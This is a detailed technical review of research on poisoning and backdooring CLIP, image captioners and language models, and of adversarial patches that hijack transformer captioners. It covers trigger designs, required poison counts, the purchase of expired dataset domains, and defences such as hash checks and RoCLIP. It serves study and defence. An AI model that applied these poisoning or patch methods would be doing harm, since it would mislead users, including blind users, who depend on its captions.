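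"Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning" (2021) showed that a few false image-text pairs can make a CLIP model give a particular picture a label chosen by an attacker. The experiments used models trained on the 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions and on 15 million pairs from YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs, with each target label picked at random from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Three planted pairs in Conceptual Captions produced the target label 40% of the time, and fifteen in YFCC did so 20% of the time. Both amount to one pair in a million, about a thousandth of the share that an earlier attack on partly labelled image datasets had needed. The poisoned models were not significantly less accurate on ordinary pictures, so the usual tests would not alert a developer to the attack.

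### A trigger that works on any picture

A backdoor needs more planted pairs than an attack on one chosen picture, but it works on pictures the attacker has never seen. Carlini and Terzis put the same patch, covering about 0.5% of the picture, on many different photographs and gave them all captions about the target label. The photographs had only the patch in common, so it was the best predictor of the captions. With 300 such pairs in Conceptual Captions, or 0.01% of the data, the trained model gave patched photographs the target label half the time.

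The backdoor experiments used between 150 and 1,500 planted pairs in a dataset of 3 million, or 0.005% to 0.05%. The paper's text gives 0.0005% as the lowest share, but that would be only 15 pairs and is probably a mistake.

The encoder had learned to produce similar vectors for almost any two images containing the patch. The vectors of two unrelated photographs typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, and adding the patch to both photographs raised it to 0.78.

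Backdoor success rates measured by comparing CLIP's image and text vectors may overstate the danger to captioners. Developers can classify images with CLIP by comparing an image's vector with the text vectors of possible labels, or by training a new classifier on the image vectors alone. Carlini and Terzis found that the backdoor could succeed against the first kind of classifier and fail against the second. A captioner's decoder, like the second kind, receives image features without the text encoder that the planted captions also helped to train.

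*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) presents a defence called RoCLIP. Thousands of correctly captioned dog pictures reinforce one another, so the similarity the model computes between each picture and its caption rises quickly early in training. A planted pair, such as a picture of a dog with a caption about basketball, lacks this reinforcement, and its similarity rises more slowly. In every third pass through the data, RoCLIP ignores the supplied captions and matches each picture with the most similar caption in a changing pool of random ones. The dog picture is then usually matched with a caption that isn't about basketball. RoCLIP also crops and recolours the pictures at random and alters words in the captions.

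In training on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, RoCLIP cut the success of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 12.5% (from 15 of the 16 attacked pictures to two) and backdoor success from 78% to zero. Accuracy on ImageNet using text labels also fell, from 9.6% to 6.63%, although a classifier trained on the image vectors improved slightly. The random alterations may account for much of the protection. In a trial with 100,000 pairs, they reduced backdoor success from 42.3% to 0.33% without the caption pool. These were weak models, and their results provide little evidence about training on hundreds of millions of pairs.

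Yang and colleagues also describe two earlier remedies. One uses a CLIP model trained on clean data to discard pairs whose image and text do not match. The other, CleanCLIP, weakens the false link between a trigger and its captions by retraining the poisoned model on clean pairs, with extra losses that compare images with images and texts with texts. Both require clean data. They were ineffective when Yang and colleagues applied them during the original training, though they were designed for a later stage.

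### Pictures that change after a dataset appears

These experiments assume that the attacker can get false pairs into the dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues asked whether this was realistic. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the builders of large datasets publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each, rather than the images. People who train on the dataset download the images from those addresses, perhaps years later. By then the owner of an address can serve a different image, and so can anyone who has bought the domain name after it lapsed.

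Carlini and colleagues checked which domains had lapsed in 2022 and used registrars' prices to estimate how much of each dataset a buyer could control for $1,000.

| Dataset | Images on lapsed domains | Images a buyer could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
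| LAION-5B, English part | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day of its release because collecting it had taken nearly a year. People were also still downloading the older datasets. The researchers bought a few lapsed domains, counted the requests they received, and detected at least 29 downloads of Conceptual Captions a month. They served no images from these domains.

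A buyer controls the pictures but not the captions, which stay fixed in the published list. An attacker can work around this by choosing addresses whose captions already suit the attack. To test this, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on it. The model gave the attacked picture the chosen ImageNet label in 60% of cases. In a second test, also with 1,000 images, a safety filter for image generators wrongly flagged the chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

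Searches of Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M found no sign that anyone had planted false pairs by taking over a domain and replacing its images. The only domain in Conceptual Captions that had changed both its owner and its images belonged to a speculator who served an advertisement in response to every request.

Carlini and colleagues proposed checking each picture against a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. The dataset's publisher lists a hash for each picture, and the downloader discards any picture that doesn't match. The publishers of six datasets, including Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M and LAION-400M, adopted this, and Carlini and colleagues added the check as an option to the most popular download program.

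Checking images against the dataset publisher's hashes discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million original images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Websites routinely resize and recompress their pictures, so a strict check discards 62% of the surviving images, most of them presumably harmless. Perceptual hashes, which allow for small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker could design a picture to pass. A matching hash also shows only that the picture is the one the publisher saw, so neither kind of hash can catch a pair that was already false when the crawler found it.

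LAION's CLIP-score filter can reject a mismatched image-text pair during collection, but it cannot check an image that someone substitutes later unless the person downloading the dataset runs the filter again.

### Captioners with planted sentences and nouns

The attacks on CLIP change which label a picture gets. In *Object-Oriented Backdoor Attack Against Image Captioning*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a captioner, Show-Attend-and-Tell, to produce a whole planted sentence. They used Flickr8k and Flickr30k, two sets of photographs with human-written captions. In 30% of the training images, they added faint noise to the regions that contained objects and replaced the captions with "you are under attack". The trained captioner wrote that sentence for 94.6% of noise-marked test pictures on Flickr8k and 97.6% on Flickr30k.

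The attack made ordinary captions modestly but noticeably worse. BLEU-4, which measures overlap in sequences of up to four words, fell by 2.4 points on Flickr8k and 1.2 on Flickr30k. The paper describes the loss as under 1%, which is true of single words but not of these longer sequences. The captioner also wrote the planted sentence for 4.9% of unaltered pictures on Flickr8k and 2.4% on Flickr30k, often enough for a developer to notice. Poisoning 30% of the data took 1,800 images in Flickr8k and 8,700 in Flickr30k, so the experiment shows what an attacker could do with full control of a dataset, but not what one could do with a few web pages.

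*Stealthy Targeted Backdoor Attacks against Image Captioning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that changed a single noun in a caption. When the trigger appeared on a person in the image, "A man sits on the chair" became "A dog sits on the chair", and the rest of the caption stayed true. A blind user who hears such a caption has little reason to doubt it.

Changing one noun in a model's captions is harder than making it produce a planted sentence. Fan and colleagues adapted five existing backdoor methods to change a single noun and poisoned 5% of Flickr8k, but each method succeeded in less than 9% of cases. A planted sentence is simple to learn because the trigger predicts every word. When only a noun is changed, the training data doesn't specify which part of the picture it refers to, so the captioner may associate "dog" with a cloud that happened to be in several of the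 poisoned photographs.

Fan and colleagues computed a faint square pattern that, when placed on the source object, led an object detector to mistake it for the target object. Training then only had to strengthen an existing link between the pattern and the target. They also included an unaltered copy of each poisoned picture with its true caption, so that the two image-caption pairs differed only in the pattern and the noun naming the object.

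| Training data | Captioner | Share poisoned | Success rate | CIDEr on ordinary pictures, clean model and poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | ResNet101-LSTM | 5% | 85.7% | 57.4 and 55.4 |
| Flickr30k | ResNet50-LSTM | 5% | 81.2% | 47.4 and 45.2 |
| COCO | ResNet101-LSTM | 2.1% | 87.1% | 91.2 and 87.7 |
| COCO | Unified VLP | 2.1% | 89.5% | 107.3 and 105.4 |
| COCO | ViT-GPT2 | 2.1% | 86.3% | 116.1 and 113.3 |

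An attempt counted as a success if the caption contained the target noun. The last two captioners use transformers, as BLIP does, and were no more resistant than the older type.

Several defences failed against this attack. STRIP superimposes other pictures on a suspect image and checks whether the output hardly changes. This would expose a trigger that always produces the same sentence, but in this attack most of the caption still depends on the scene. Two other methods, which check whether poisoned examples form a separate group in the model's internal features, could not distinguish them from clean ones.

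Careful human-written captions, such as those in Flickr8k, Flickr30k and COCO, do not protect a captioner from backdoors once an attacker can edit some of them. Having people write the captions does make it harder to get false pairs into the dataset.

Later studies examined captioners that use large language models as decoders. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* describes an attack that makes BLIP-2 insert a fixed phrase into an otherwise accurate caption.

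That 2026 thesis calls the attack TrojVLM. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) compares several triggers on BLIP-2. A pattern blended into the whole picture succeeded every time on Flickr8k, Flickr30k and COCO, and lowered CIDEr on ordinary COCO pictures only from 144.5 to 141.1. The paper also reports that a concept in the scene can serve as the trigger about as well as a visible pattern.

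*Phantasia* (2026) tests a more flexible attack. Its backdoor makes a vision-language model answer a question chosen by the attacker, using the objects actually in the picture, so the output varies with the picture. Tripling the number of poisoned examples from 1,000 to 3,000 barely raised the attack's success rate on captions, from 20.42% to 20.51%. The paper takes this as proof that the attack needs little poisoned data, but about four in five attempts failed with either amount. The same attack succeeded about 73% of the time when the model was answering questions.

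### From a poisoned encoder to its captioners

Most of these attacks poison the captioner's own training data. But captioners often reuse a published encoder and keep its weights fixed, so a fault in the encoder could affect many of them. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, tested this with two general vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 (which uses a CLIP encoder) and MiniGPT-4 (which uses an EVA encoder).

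The researchers retrained the finished encoders directly and did not poison any image-text pairs. Their loss trained an encoder to give any picture with an invisible trigger the features of one target picture, while leaving the features of other pictures unchanged. The trigger changed no pixel value by more than 8/255. When the researchers attached the altered encoders to the language models, LLaVA described the target scene for every triggered picture and MiniGPT-4 did so for 98–99% of them. In one example, LLaVA described a bus at a stop as a painting of a smiling woman, possibly the Mona Lisa.

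LLaVA's scores on ordinary pictures fell by 1.4 points on average. The altered encoder also worked unchanged in a larger, 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. A single perturbation of the same strength, computed against the original CLIP encoder, produced the target caption for 21% of COCO pictures, so most of the attack's effect came from the altered weights.

This experiment shows that a captioner can inherit a backdoor from its encoder, but the attacker in it publishes a sabotaged encoder rather than planting pairs on the web. Liu and Zhang's evidence suggests that planted pairs have little effect. They applied Carlini and Terzis's method to two CLIP encoders and measured how closely COCO pictures containing the trigger resembled the target picture. The average similarity rose from 0.120 to 0.126 in one encoder and from 0.232 to 0.265 in the other.

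Liu and Zhang suggest two reasons. Contrastive training compares pictures and captions as vectors of only a few hundred numbers, which lose details of the target picture's features, and the attacker cannot predict exactly which features the trigger will produce. This fits with Carlini and Terzis's finding that patched pictures come to resemble one another, because they can do so without resembling the target. LLaVA also takes its input from the encoder's inner layers, which hold tens of thousands of numbers, not from the short vector that contrastive training compares with the captions.

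Matching one particular picture is a strict test, though. An attacker who only wants the captioner to write "cat" instead of "dog" can succeed with a much looser match, and the similarity scores do not show what a decoder would have written. Planted pairs plausibly threaten captioners built on CLIP, but these results are much weaker evidence for that risk than for the risk from a sabotaged encoder.

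Backdoors in downloaded encoders are also hard to detect. The detection method DECREE searches for a small change to images that makes an encoder give very different pictures nearly the same features. It detected an older backdoor in both encoders but missed this one, because Liu and Zhang had trained theirs to ignore every such change except the real trigger. Getting the encoder from its original publisher would avoid this attack, but not poison in the publisher's own training data.

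### A fixed share or a fixed number

A larger dataset forces an attacker to plant more false pairs only if the attack needs a fixed share of the data. If that share is 0.01%, for example, the attacker must plant 300 pairs in Conceptual Captions and 40,000 in LAION-400M. If the attack instead needs a fixed number of pairs, such as 300, the same number is enough for both datasets and makes up only 0.000075% of LAION-400M.

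Carlini and Terzis used smaller subsets of Conceptual Captions to test whether a backdoor depends on the number of planted pairs or on their share of the data. With 300 planted pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset held 50,000 pairs or 3 million, although the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 planted pairs, it kept its strength in datasets of up to a million pairs and weakened at two and three million. So the number matters much more than the share, but dilution has some effect when the number is small. Larger models were also easier to poison. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million learned it in only some runs, and one with 30 million learned it every time.

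*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which poisons CLIP through the text, kept the share of planted pairs fixed while the dataset grew. Attack success rose quickly until the number of planted pairs was large enough and then flattened out, so the share alone did not determine success. On YFCC, attacks on single targets stopped improving at 35 planted pairs per target.

Results from larger datasets are harder to interpret. Fifteen planted pairs in YFCC succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 40% for three pairs in Conceptual Captions, which would be unexpected if success depended only on the number of pairs. But Carlini and Terzis based each rate on 32 trained models, so the rates are only about two standard errors apart, and the two datasets differ in more than size. The test on LAION-400M used 1,000 replaced images, or 0.00025% of the data, which is two and a half times the share that three pairs made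 up in Conceptual Captions. Without results for smaller numbers, that test is compatible with success depending on either the number of planted pairs or their share of the data.

The most thorough test used text models rather than captioning models. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, then checked whether the phrase made the models produce gibberish.

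Planting 250 documents worked at every model size, but 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. Larger models trained on more text, which diluted the planted documents, but they might have made up for this by learning better from few examples. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the number of planted documents still mattered far more than their share. The same was true when they fine-tuned an existing model and increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

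Further training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. This gives some support for retraining as a defence, but the backdoors faded at different rates, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether any would survive the full training that turns a language model into an assistant. They also did not establish whether more complex behaviours need more planted examples. This matters for captioners because a backdoored captioner has to connect a visual trigger with particular words, which is more complex than producing gibberish.

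Making a web dataset larger does not dilute poisoned examples much, and a longer list of web addresses gives an attacker more places to plant them. But size is a danger only because outsiders can add to the data. If a company trained a captioner on 400 million of its own captioned photographs, a stranger would have no obvious way to add false pairs.

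## Small patches that steer a transformer captioner, 2022–2026

An attacker without access to the training data can still alter a picture before it reaches the captioner. Early attacks on captioners made very faint changes across the whole picture. From 2022, researchers attacked transformers, the type of network that BLIP uses as its encoder, by changing only a few small squares of the picture, with no limit on how strong those changes could be.

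### How one patch influences all the others

In every layer, a vision transformer mixes the vectors of the picture's patches through self-attention. The layer multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value, each a list of $d$ numbers. With the queries, keys and values as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, it computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V.$$

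The product $QK^\top$ contains a score for every pair of patches. The score is high when one patch's query and the other's key point the same way. Softmax turns each patch's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The patch's output is the weighted average of all the values, using those weights.

Suppose a picture has only three patches, showing grass, a dog and the sky. Each vector has four numbers, so $\sqrt d=2$, and the query of the grass patch is (2, 0, 1, 1). An attacker changes the pixels of the sky patch so that its key becomes (3, 3, 3, 3). These numbers are invented.

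| Patch | Key | Score before | Weight before | Score after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 30.7% | 1.0 | 0.7% |
| Dog | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1.5 | 50.6% | 1.5 | 1.1% |
| Sky | (0, 1, 0, 1), then (3, 3, 3, 3) | 0.5 | 18.6% | 6.0 | 98.2% |

Before the attack, half of what the grass patch took in came from the dog patch, but afterwards nearly all of it comes from a patch whose pixels the attacker controls. The same key also gets high scores from other queries. For example, the dog patch's query might be (1, 1, 2, 0), which would also give the sky patch a score of 6. Besides being large, the key has to point in the direction that the queries share, because (−3, −3, −3, −3) is just as large and would get almost no weight.

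Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, found that trained transformers often meet this condition. The queries lie close together in one cluster and the keys in another, so moving a single key towards the queries can make it the best match for most of them. The transformer's design makes this attack possible, and training makes it easier by increasing how strongly a small change in a patch can affect the scores. In the first layer of one transformer, the combined query and key matrices could scale a vector by a factor of at most 0.80 before training and 61 afterwards.

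A real transformer encoder is harder to take over than the example suggests, because each layer runs several sets of queries and keys in parallel and adds the result to each patch's existing vector. In a convolutional network, by contrast, a patch affects distant parts of the picture only gradually, as each layer combines neighbouring regions.

### Transformers compared with convolutional networks

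Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, tested whether this route makes transformers easier to fool. Their attack picks the patch that receives the most attention from the others in the fifth layer, then changes its pixels without any limit on their strength. It raises the sum

$$J_{\text{CE}}+\alpha\sum_{l,h,i}a_p^{(l,h,i)},$$

where $J_{\text{CE}}$ is the classifier's ordinary loss, $a_p^{(l,h,i)}$ is the weight that patch $i$ gives the altered patch $p$ in set $h$ of layer $l$, and α is a small constant.

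One study compared DeiT, a family of transformer classifiers, with ResNet, a family of convolutional ones, on 2,500 ImageNet photographs. Altering one patch, 1/196 of the picture, reduced the accuracy of DeiT-S from about 80% to 6.25%. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a convolutional network that needs similar computation, fell to 24%. The largest models were nearly equal under the attack, at 22.1% for DeiT-B and 22.6% for ResNet-152.

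These figures come from a version without the attention term. Adding that term lowered DeiT-B's accuracy by only three more points, and only after Fu and colleagues removed the part of the term's gradient that conflicted with the ordinary loss. When they added the two terms without this step, DeiT-B kept 63% accuracy. Choosing the patch at random worked nearly as well on DeiT-S, leaving it with 7.4% accuracy. An attacker can therefore exploit a transformer's weakness to patches without targeting attention directly.

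The ranking reverses when the attacker may make only small changes. The table gives accuracy after an attack on one patch.

| Most that a pixel value may change | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| 32/255 | 45.8% | 35.2% |
| 128/255 | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| No limit | 6.3% | 24.0% |

Transformers also did better against faint changes spread over the whole picture. When each pixel value could change by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of a grey level, DeiT-S kept 53.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 35.0%. So whether a transformer is the weaker design depends on the attack.

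The two families had been trained differently, which could explain part of the gap. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, by Gu, Tresp and Qin, therefore compared DeiT-small and ResNet-50 trained with identical settings. One adversarial patch fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of the pictures that both models had classified correctly, compared with 30.6% for ResNet-50. When ordinary damage such as noise or blur affected 96 of the 196 patches, DeiT-small had the lower error rate, at 7.4% compared with 18.2% for ResNet-50. Maps of the attention weights suggest that the transformer did better on ordinary damage because it gave little weight to the damaged patches, and that an attacker could use the same flexibility to increase the weight of an adversarial patch.

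Gu and colleagues propose dividing the attention scores by a constant before the softmax so that no patch can dominate. In the three-patch example, dividing by 4 would cut the sky patch's weight from 98% to 62%. The method made their transformers more robust, but it also flattens the weights on ordinary pictures, where the model may need to weight one object heavily.

The position of the patch matters less for a transformer than for a convolutional network. A patch in a corner fooled ResNet-18 on 17–22% of pictures, and a patch near the centre fooled it on up to 60%. The rate for DeiT-tiny was similar wherever the patch was placed, so an attacker can put the patch in the background and leave the main subject untouched.

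Lovisotto and colleagues placed their patch in the top left corner. They found that gradient attacks tend not to exploit the attention weights, because the gradient through those weights is typically about a twentieth of the gradient through the values. Their attack adds a term that raises the altered patch's score before the softmax, where the gradient is larger. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with one altered patch of 16 by 16 pixels.

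| Classifier | Picture width in pixels | Unaltered | Ordinary loss only | With the score term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 224 | 80.6% | 49.0% | – |
| DeiT-B | 224 | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B | 224 | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-B | 384 | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |
| ViT-B | 384 | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |

DeiT-B and ViT-B have the same architecture but different training, and at the larger size their accuracies under attack are almost 39 points apart. According to Gu and colleagues, ViT had a pretraining stage that DeiT lacked, while DeiT relied more on artificially varied pictures. Either difference could explain the gap. It is as large as many of those between transformers and convolutional networks, so architecture alone poorly predicts how a model will respond to a patch.

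### A printed patch on a jacket

A patch that fools a classifier might not control a whole sentence, because classifiers have no decoder. In *CAPatch*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether patches that people could print and wear could control a caption. They attacked three captioners, none of which were transformers. Two used a convolutional encoder, and the third used Faster R-CNN, an object detector that extracts features from boxes around likely objects. All three had recurrent decoders that used attention to select image features for each word.

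Zhang and colleagues first made patches that fool only the encoder's classifier. A patch aimed at the label "bird" added that word to 32.1% of Show-Attend-and-Tell's captions, but the captions usually still described the rest of the scene. One became "A horse is eating a large bird in the grass." To replace the whole caption, they optimised the patch against the complete captioner. They used a loss for the target caption, an attention loss that made the decoder attend more to the patch, and, for the object detector, a loss that made it place more boxes over the patch.

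The attention loss applied only to content words such as "bird" and "water", since the decoder relies mostly on the preceding words to produce "a" or "of". Too much attention to the patch produced faulty sentences such as "A bird is flying over a bird."

A printed patch also has to keep working despite changes in angle, distance and light. Zhang and colleagues smoothed their patch's colours and trained it at random sizes, rotations, brightnesses and contrasts on thousands of COCO pictures. Four volunteers then wore a 30 cm square print, designed to produce the caption "A bird is flying over a body of water", in front of a phone camera. At 1080p, the attack replaced the caption in 94.5% of video frames and removed the mention of a person in all of them. At 360p, it replaced the caption in only 17% of frames on average, because the camera lost the fine detail.

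Each of these rates comes from a few five-second videos whose frames are nearly identical, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent frames would be. In a longer test, the patch replaced the caption in over 80% of frames when the wearer stood between 0.9 and 2.9 metres from the camera. Anyone in the room could see the patch, but a person who relied on an automatic log of the footage would read a false caption about a bird.

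These models were trained to caption images on COCO, so a patch can control a caption even when the model has no transformer encoder and wasn't trained on noisy web text.

### Attention as a guide for a search without gradients

Both of these attacks on attention need the model's gradients. *AICAttack* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using an attention map from one captioner, Show-Attend-and-Tell, to choose which pixels to change in attacks on other captioners, including BLIP. It sums the map's weights over all the words in the caption and keeps the half of the picture with the highest totals as candidates for change.

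The attack then searches this area by differential evolution, a method that improves a population of candidate solutions by trial and error. Each candidate is a list of pixel positions and colour changes. New candidates come from combining three old ones chosen at random,

$$x_{\text{new}}=x_{1}+\lambda\,(x_{2}-x_{3}),$$

with λ set to 0.5. A candidate survives if it makes the caption's BLEU score fall further. For BLIP, the search changed 1,000 pixels by up to 50 grey levels each and ran for five rounds.

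The effect on BLIP was modest, and little of it came from attention. The table shows how much BLEU fell on COCO, in points out of 100.

| How the attack chose its pixels | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.9 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| From the summed attention map | 6.0 | 10.4 | 6.6 |

BLIP's BLEU-1 score before the attack was 73.1, so most of its words still matched the human captions. Li and colleagues report that their search beat gradient methods, but they limited the gradient methods to changes of 8 grey levels and allowed their own search 50. The size of the effect on Show-Attend-and-Tell is also uncertain, because BLEU-1 fell by 12.7 points in the main experiment but by 59 in a later one on retraining.

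This attack only makes a caption worse, and each search needs many captions from the target model. It shows that an attacker can do some damage through a service that returns only text. However, one captioner's attention map weakly predicts which pixels matter in another.

### One pattern for every picture

Parekh adapted Patch-Fool to BLIP in the attack called CaptionFool. Unlike Patch-Fool, which computes a new change for each picture, CaptionFool looks for one pattern that works on any picture, as the universal perturbations against classifiers did. It searches for a pattern δ and a mask $M$ that minimise

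$$\sum_{x\in X} L\big(x+\delta\odot M,\;\hat S\big),$$

where $L$ is the captioning loss, $\hat S$ is the target caption, $X$ is a small set of pictures, and $\delta\odot M$ keeps the pattern only in the patches that the mask selects.

BLIP's input contains 576 image patches. Parekh counts 577 by including the class token, an extra vector for the whole picture that has no pixels to alter. Seven altered patches contain 1,792 pixels, or 1.2% of the picture.

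Parekh optimised the pattern on 20 photographs from Flickr30k. For each photograph, the method ranks the patches by the attention they receive in one layer of the encoder, and the mask consists of the positions that rank highest most often. The attack runs BLIP on the altered photographs for 150 rounds with a target caption of the form "a picture of a cake". Each round changes the pattern to lower the captioning loss for that target and to draw more attention in the encoder's first six layers. The attack requires the model's weights but not its training data.

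The test used 50 COCO photographs that were left out of the optimisation. The table shows the success rates for neutral target words, with averages recomputed from the individual rates.

| Target word | 3 patches | 5 patches | 7 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| balloon | 78% | 88% | 92% |
| pillow | 76% | 86% | 98% |
| mat | 68% | 88% | 98% |
| dough | 24% | 80% | 86% |
| bottle | 80% | 80% | 98% |
| bulbs | 14% | 80% | 90% |
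| colonel | 22% | 74% | 94% |
| cake | 62% | 92% | 100% |
| embonpoint | 34% | 96% | 94% |
| eschew | 34% | 62% | 94% |
| wires | 10% | 86% | 94% |
| Average | 46% | 83% | 94% |

Parekh gives the average for three patches as 52%, but the individual rates don't support that figure. The stated averages for five and seven patches, 84% and 94%, are correct or nearly correct. The 96% in the published range of 94–96% comes from a separate list of insults, whose individual rates average 93%. These corrections don't change the main result. But with 50 photographs per word, a rate of 94% means 47 successes, and the true rate could plausibly be between 84% and 98%.

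Parekh presents CaptionFool as producing arbitrary captions but does not define success, and the examples suggest that the target word only had to appear. One caption for the target "bottle" reads "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle". If so, the result resembles Show-and-Fool's keyword attack more than its full-sentence attack. CaptionFool's advantage is that it computes the pattern once for all pictures.

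Parekh states that none of the chosen words occurs in COCO's training captions. This cannot be right for "bottle" and "cake", which are standard COCO object categories. But "embonpoint", an old-fashioned word for plumpness, and "eschew", a verb that makes no sense after "a picture of a", also reached 94%. The decoder's learned bias toward ordinary captions, which had hindered some attacks on earlier captioners, offered little protection here.

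The attack seems to work better when the altered pixels are concentrated in whole patches. When Parekh scattered them over the picture instead, it took 30,000 altered pixels, almost 17 times as many as in seven patches, to get "cake" into 82% of captions. This fits Fu and colleagues' finding that transformers are most vulnerable when an attacker changes many pixels within one patch.

It is less certain that the attack works by capturing attention, because Parekh did not report how it performs without the attention term. The algorithm adds that term's gradient to the captioning gradient with a fixed weight, and in Fu and colleagues' tests a plain sum of this kind weakened the attack considerably. The captioning loss may therefore account for most of the attack's effect.

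The patches may also be easy to see. Patch-Fool does not limit the strength of a change, and Parekh's version keeps the pattern within limits that the paper does not specify. On a picture displayed 12 cm wide, each patch would be a 5 mm square, and seven squares of strong noise would be noticeable to a sighted person.

Parekh tested only BLIP, so the result does not show whether the pattern would work on BLIP-2 or on a commercial model whose weights are secret. It also does not show whether the weakness comes from BLIP's encoder-decoder design or its large training set.

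## Captioners built on shared web-trained encoders, 2022–2026

CaptionFool needed BLIP's weights, which anyone can download. Companies that sell captioning services usually keep their models secret, but secrecy gives less protection when an attacker can obtain one of the model's parts or a close equivalent. Many recent captioners have such a part because their developers connected a published image encoder, often CLIP, to a large language model.

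### A public encoder and a large language model

A language model trained on text cannot use an image encoder's vectors as they are, so a small connecting module converts them. LLaVA uses a few simple layers to turn each image vector into the kind of vector the language model normally receives for a word. BLIP-2 uses a small transformer called the Q-Former to extract image information and pass it to the language model. OpenFlamingo adds cross-attention layers inside the language model, where the text supplies the queries and the image supplies the keys and values.

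The image encoder holds a small share of a model's parameters. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, counted the parameters of four open models and found that the encoder's share ranged from 1.6% in FastVLM to 18% in the smallest Qwen2.5-VL. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model uses the same encoder as the smallest one, but there it makes up only 0.9% of the parameters. An attacker who targets only the encoder can therefore prepare an image to attack a very large model on modest hardware.

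### Why matching the features is enough

Write $E$ for the encoder, $C$ for the connecting module and $D$ for the language model with a fixed prompt. The caption of a picture $x$ is then

$$\text{caption}(x)=D\big(C(E(x))\big).$$

Suppose an altered picture $x+\delta$ and an unrelated picture $t$ have exactly the same features, so that $E(x+\delta)=E(t)$. The language model then receives the same input for both pictures. If it chooses words by a deterministic rule, it writes the same caption, and if it draws words at random, it draws them with the same probabilities. A better language model would not help, because it would still receive no information about the original scene.

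A near match can also be enough. Suppose that moving the features by a distance $\eta$ changes the score of each possible next word by at most $K\eta$. If the altered picture's features lie within $\eta$ of the target's, and each word of the target caption outscores its closest rival by more than $2K\eta$, the model still writes the target caption word for word. With $K=2$ and $\eta=0.3$, for example, the lead must exceed 1.2.

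The attacker therefore looks for a small change that brings the two sets of features together:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(t)\big),$$

where $f$ is an encoder the attacker has and $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value. This is the same idea as the feature attack on Show-and-Tell, which minimised a squared distance. The choice of $f$ matters, however. Many attacks match only the single vector that summarises the whole picture, while a model such as LLaVA reads the vectors of the separate patches, and those can still describe the original scene.

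Zini and colleagues tested what an attacker can achieve using only the encoder. They paired each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a random target photograph and ran 50 rounds of optimisation through the encoder. They used a small language model, Granite-4.0-micro, to judge whether the resulting one-sentence description matched the target (for a targeted attack) or differed from the original description (for an untargeted one). Budgets in the table are fractions of the full pixel range.

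| Model | Untargeted, budget 0.05 | Targeted, budget 0.05 | Targeted, budget 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

Zini and colleagues call Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust to targeted attacks. That is doubtful, because the untargeted attack succeeded on it 93% of the time. Quadrupling the targeted attack's budget made no difference, which probably means the search had stalled. The targeted attack also ran for only fifty rounds, while those on OpenFlamingo needed hundreds.

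Schlarmann and Hein used gradients from the whole OpenFlamingo model, not just its encoder, which gave them much more control over the captions. At a budget of 4/255, OpenFlamingo wrote "Please reset your password" for every picture and the longer sentence about vaccine side effects for 83.8% of them. The untargeted attack at the same budget reduced the CIDEr score on COCO to 1.69, below the score of shuffled human captions. With four captioned example pictures in the prompt, the model's CIDEr score still fell from 94.56 to 11.30 at 1/255, even though the attacker changed only the picture the model had to caption.

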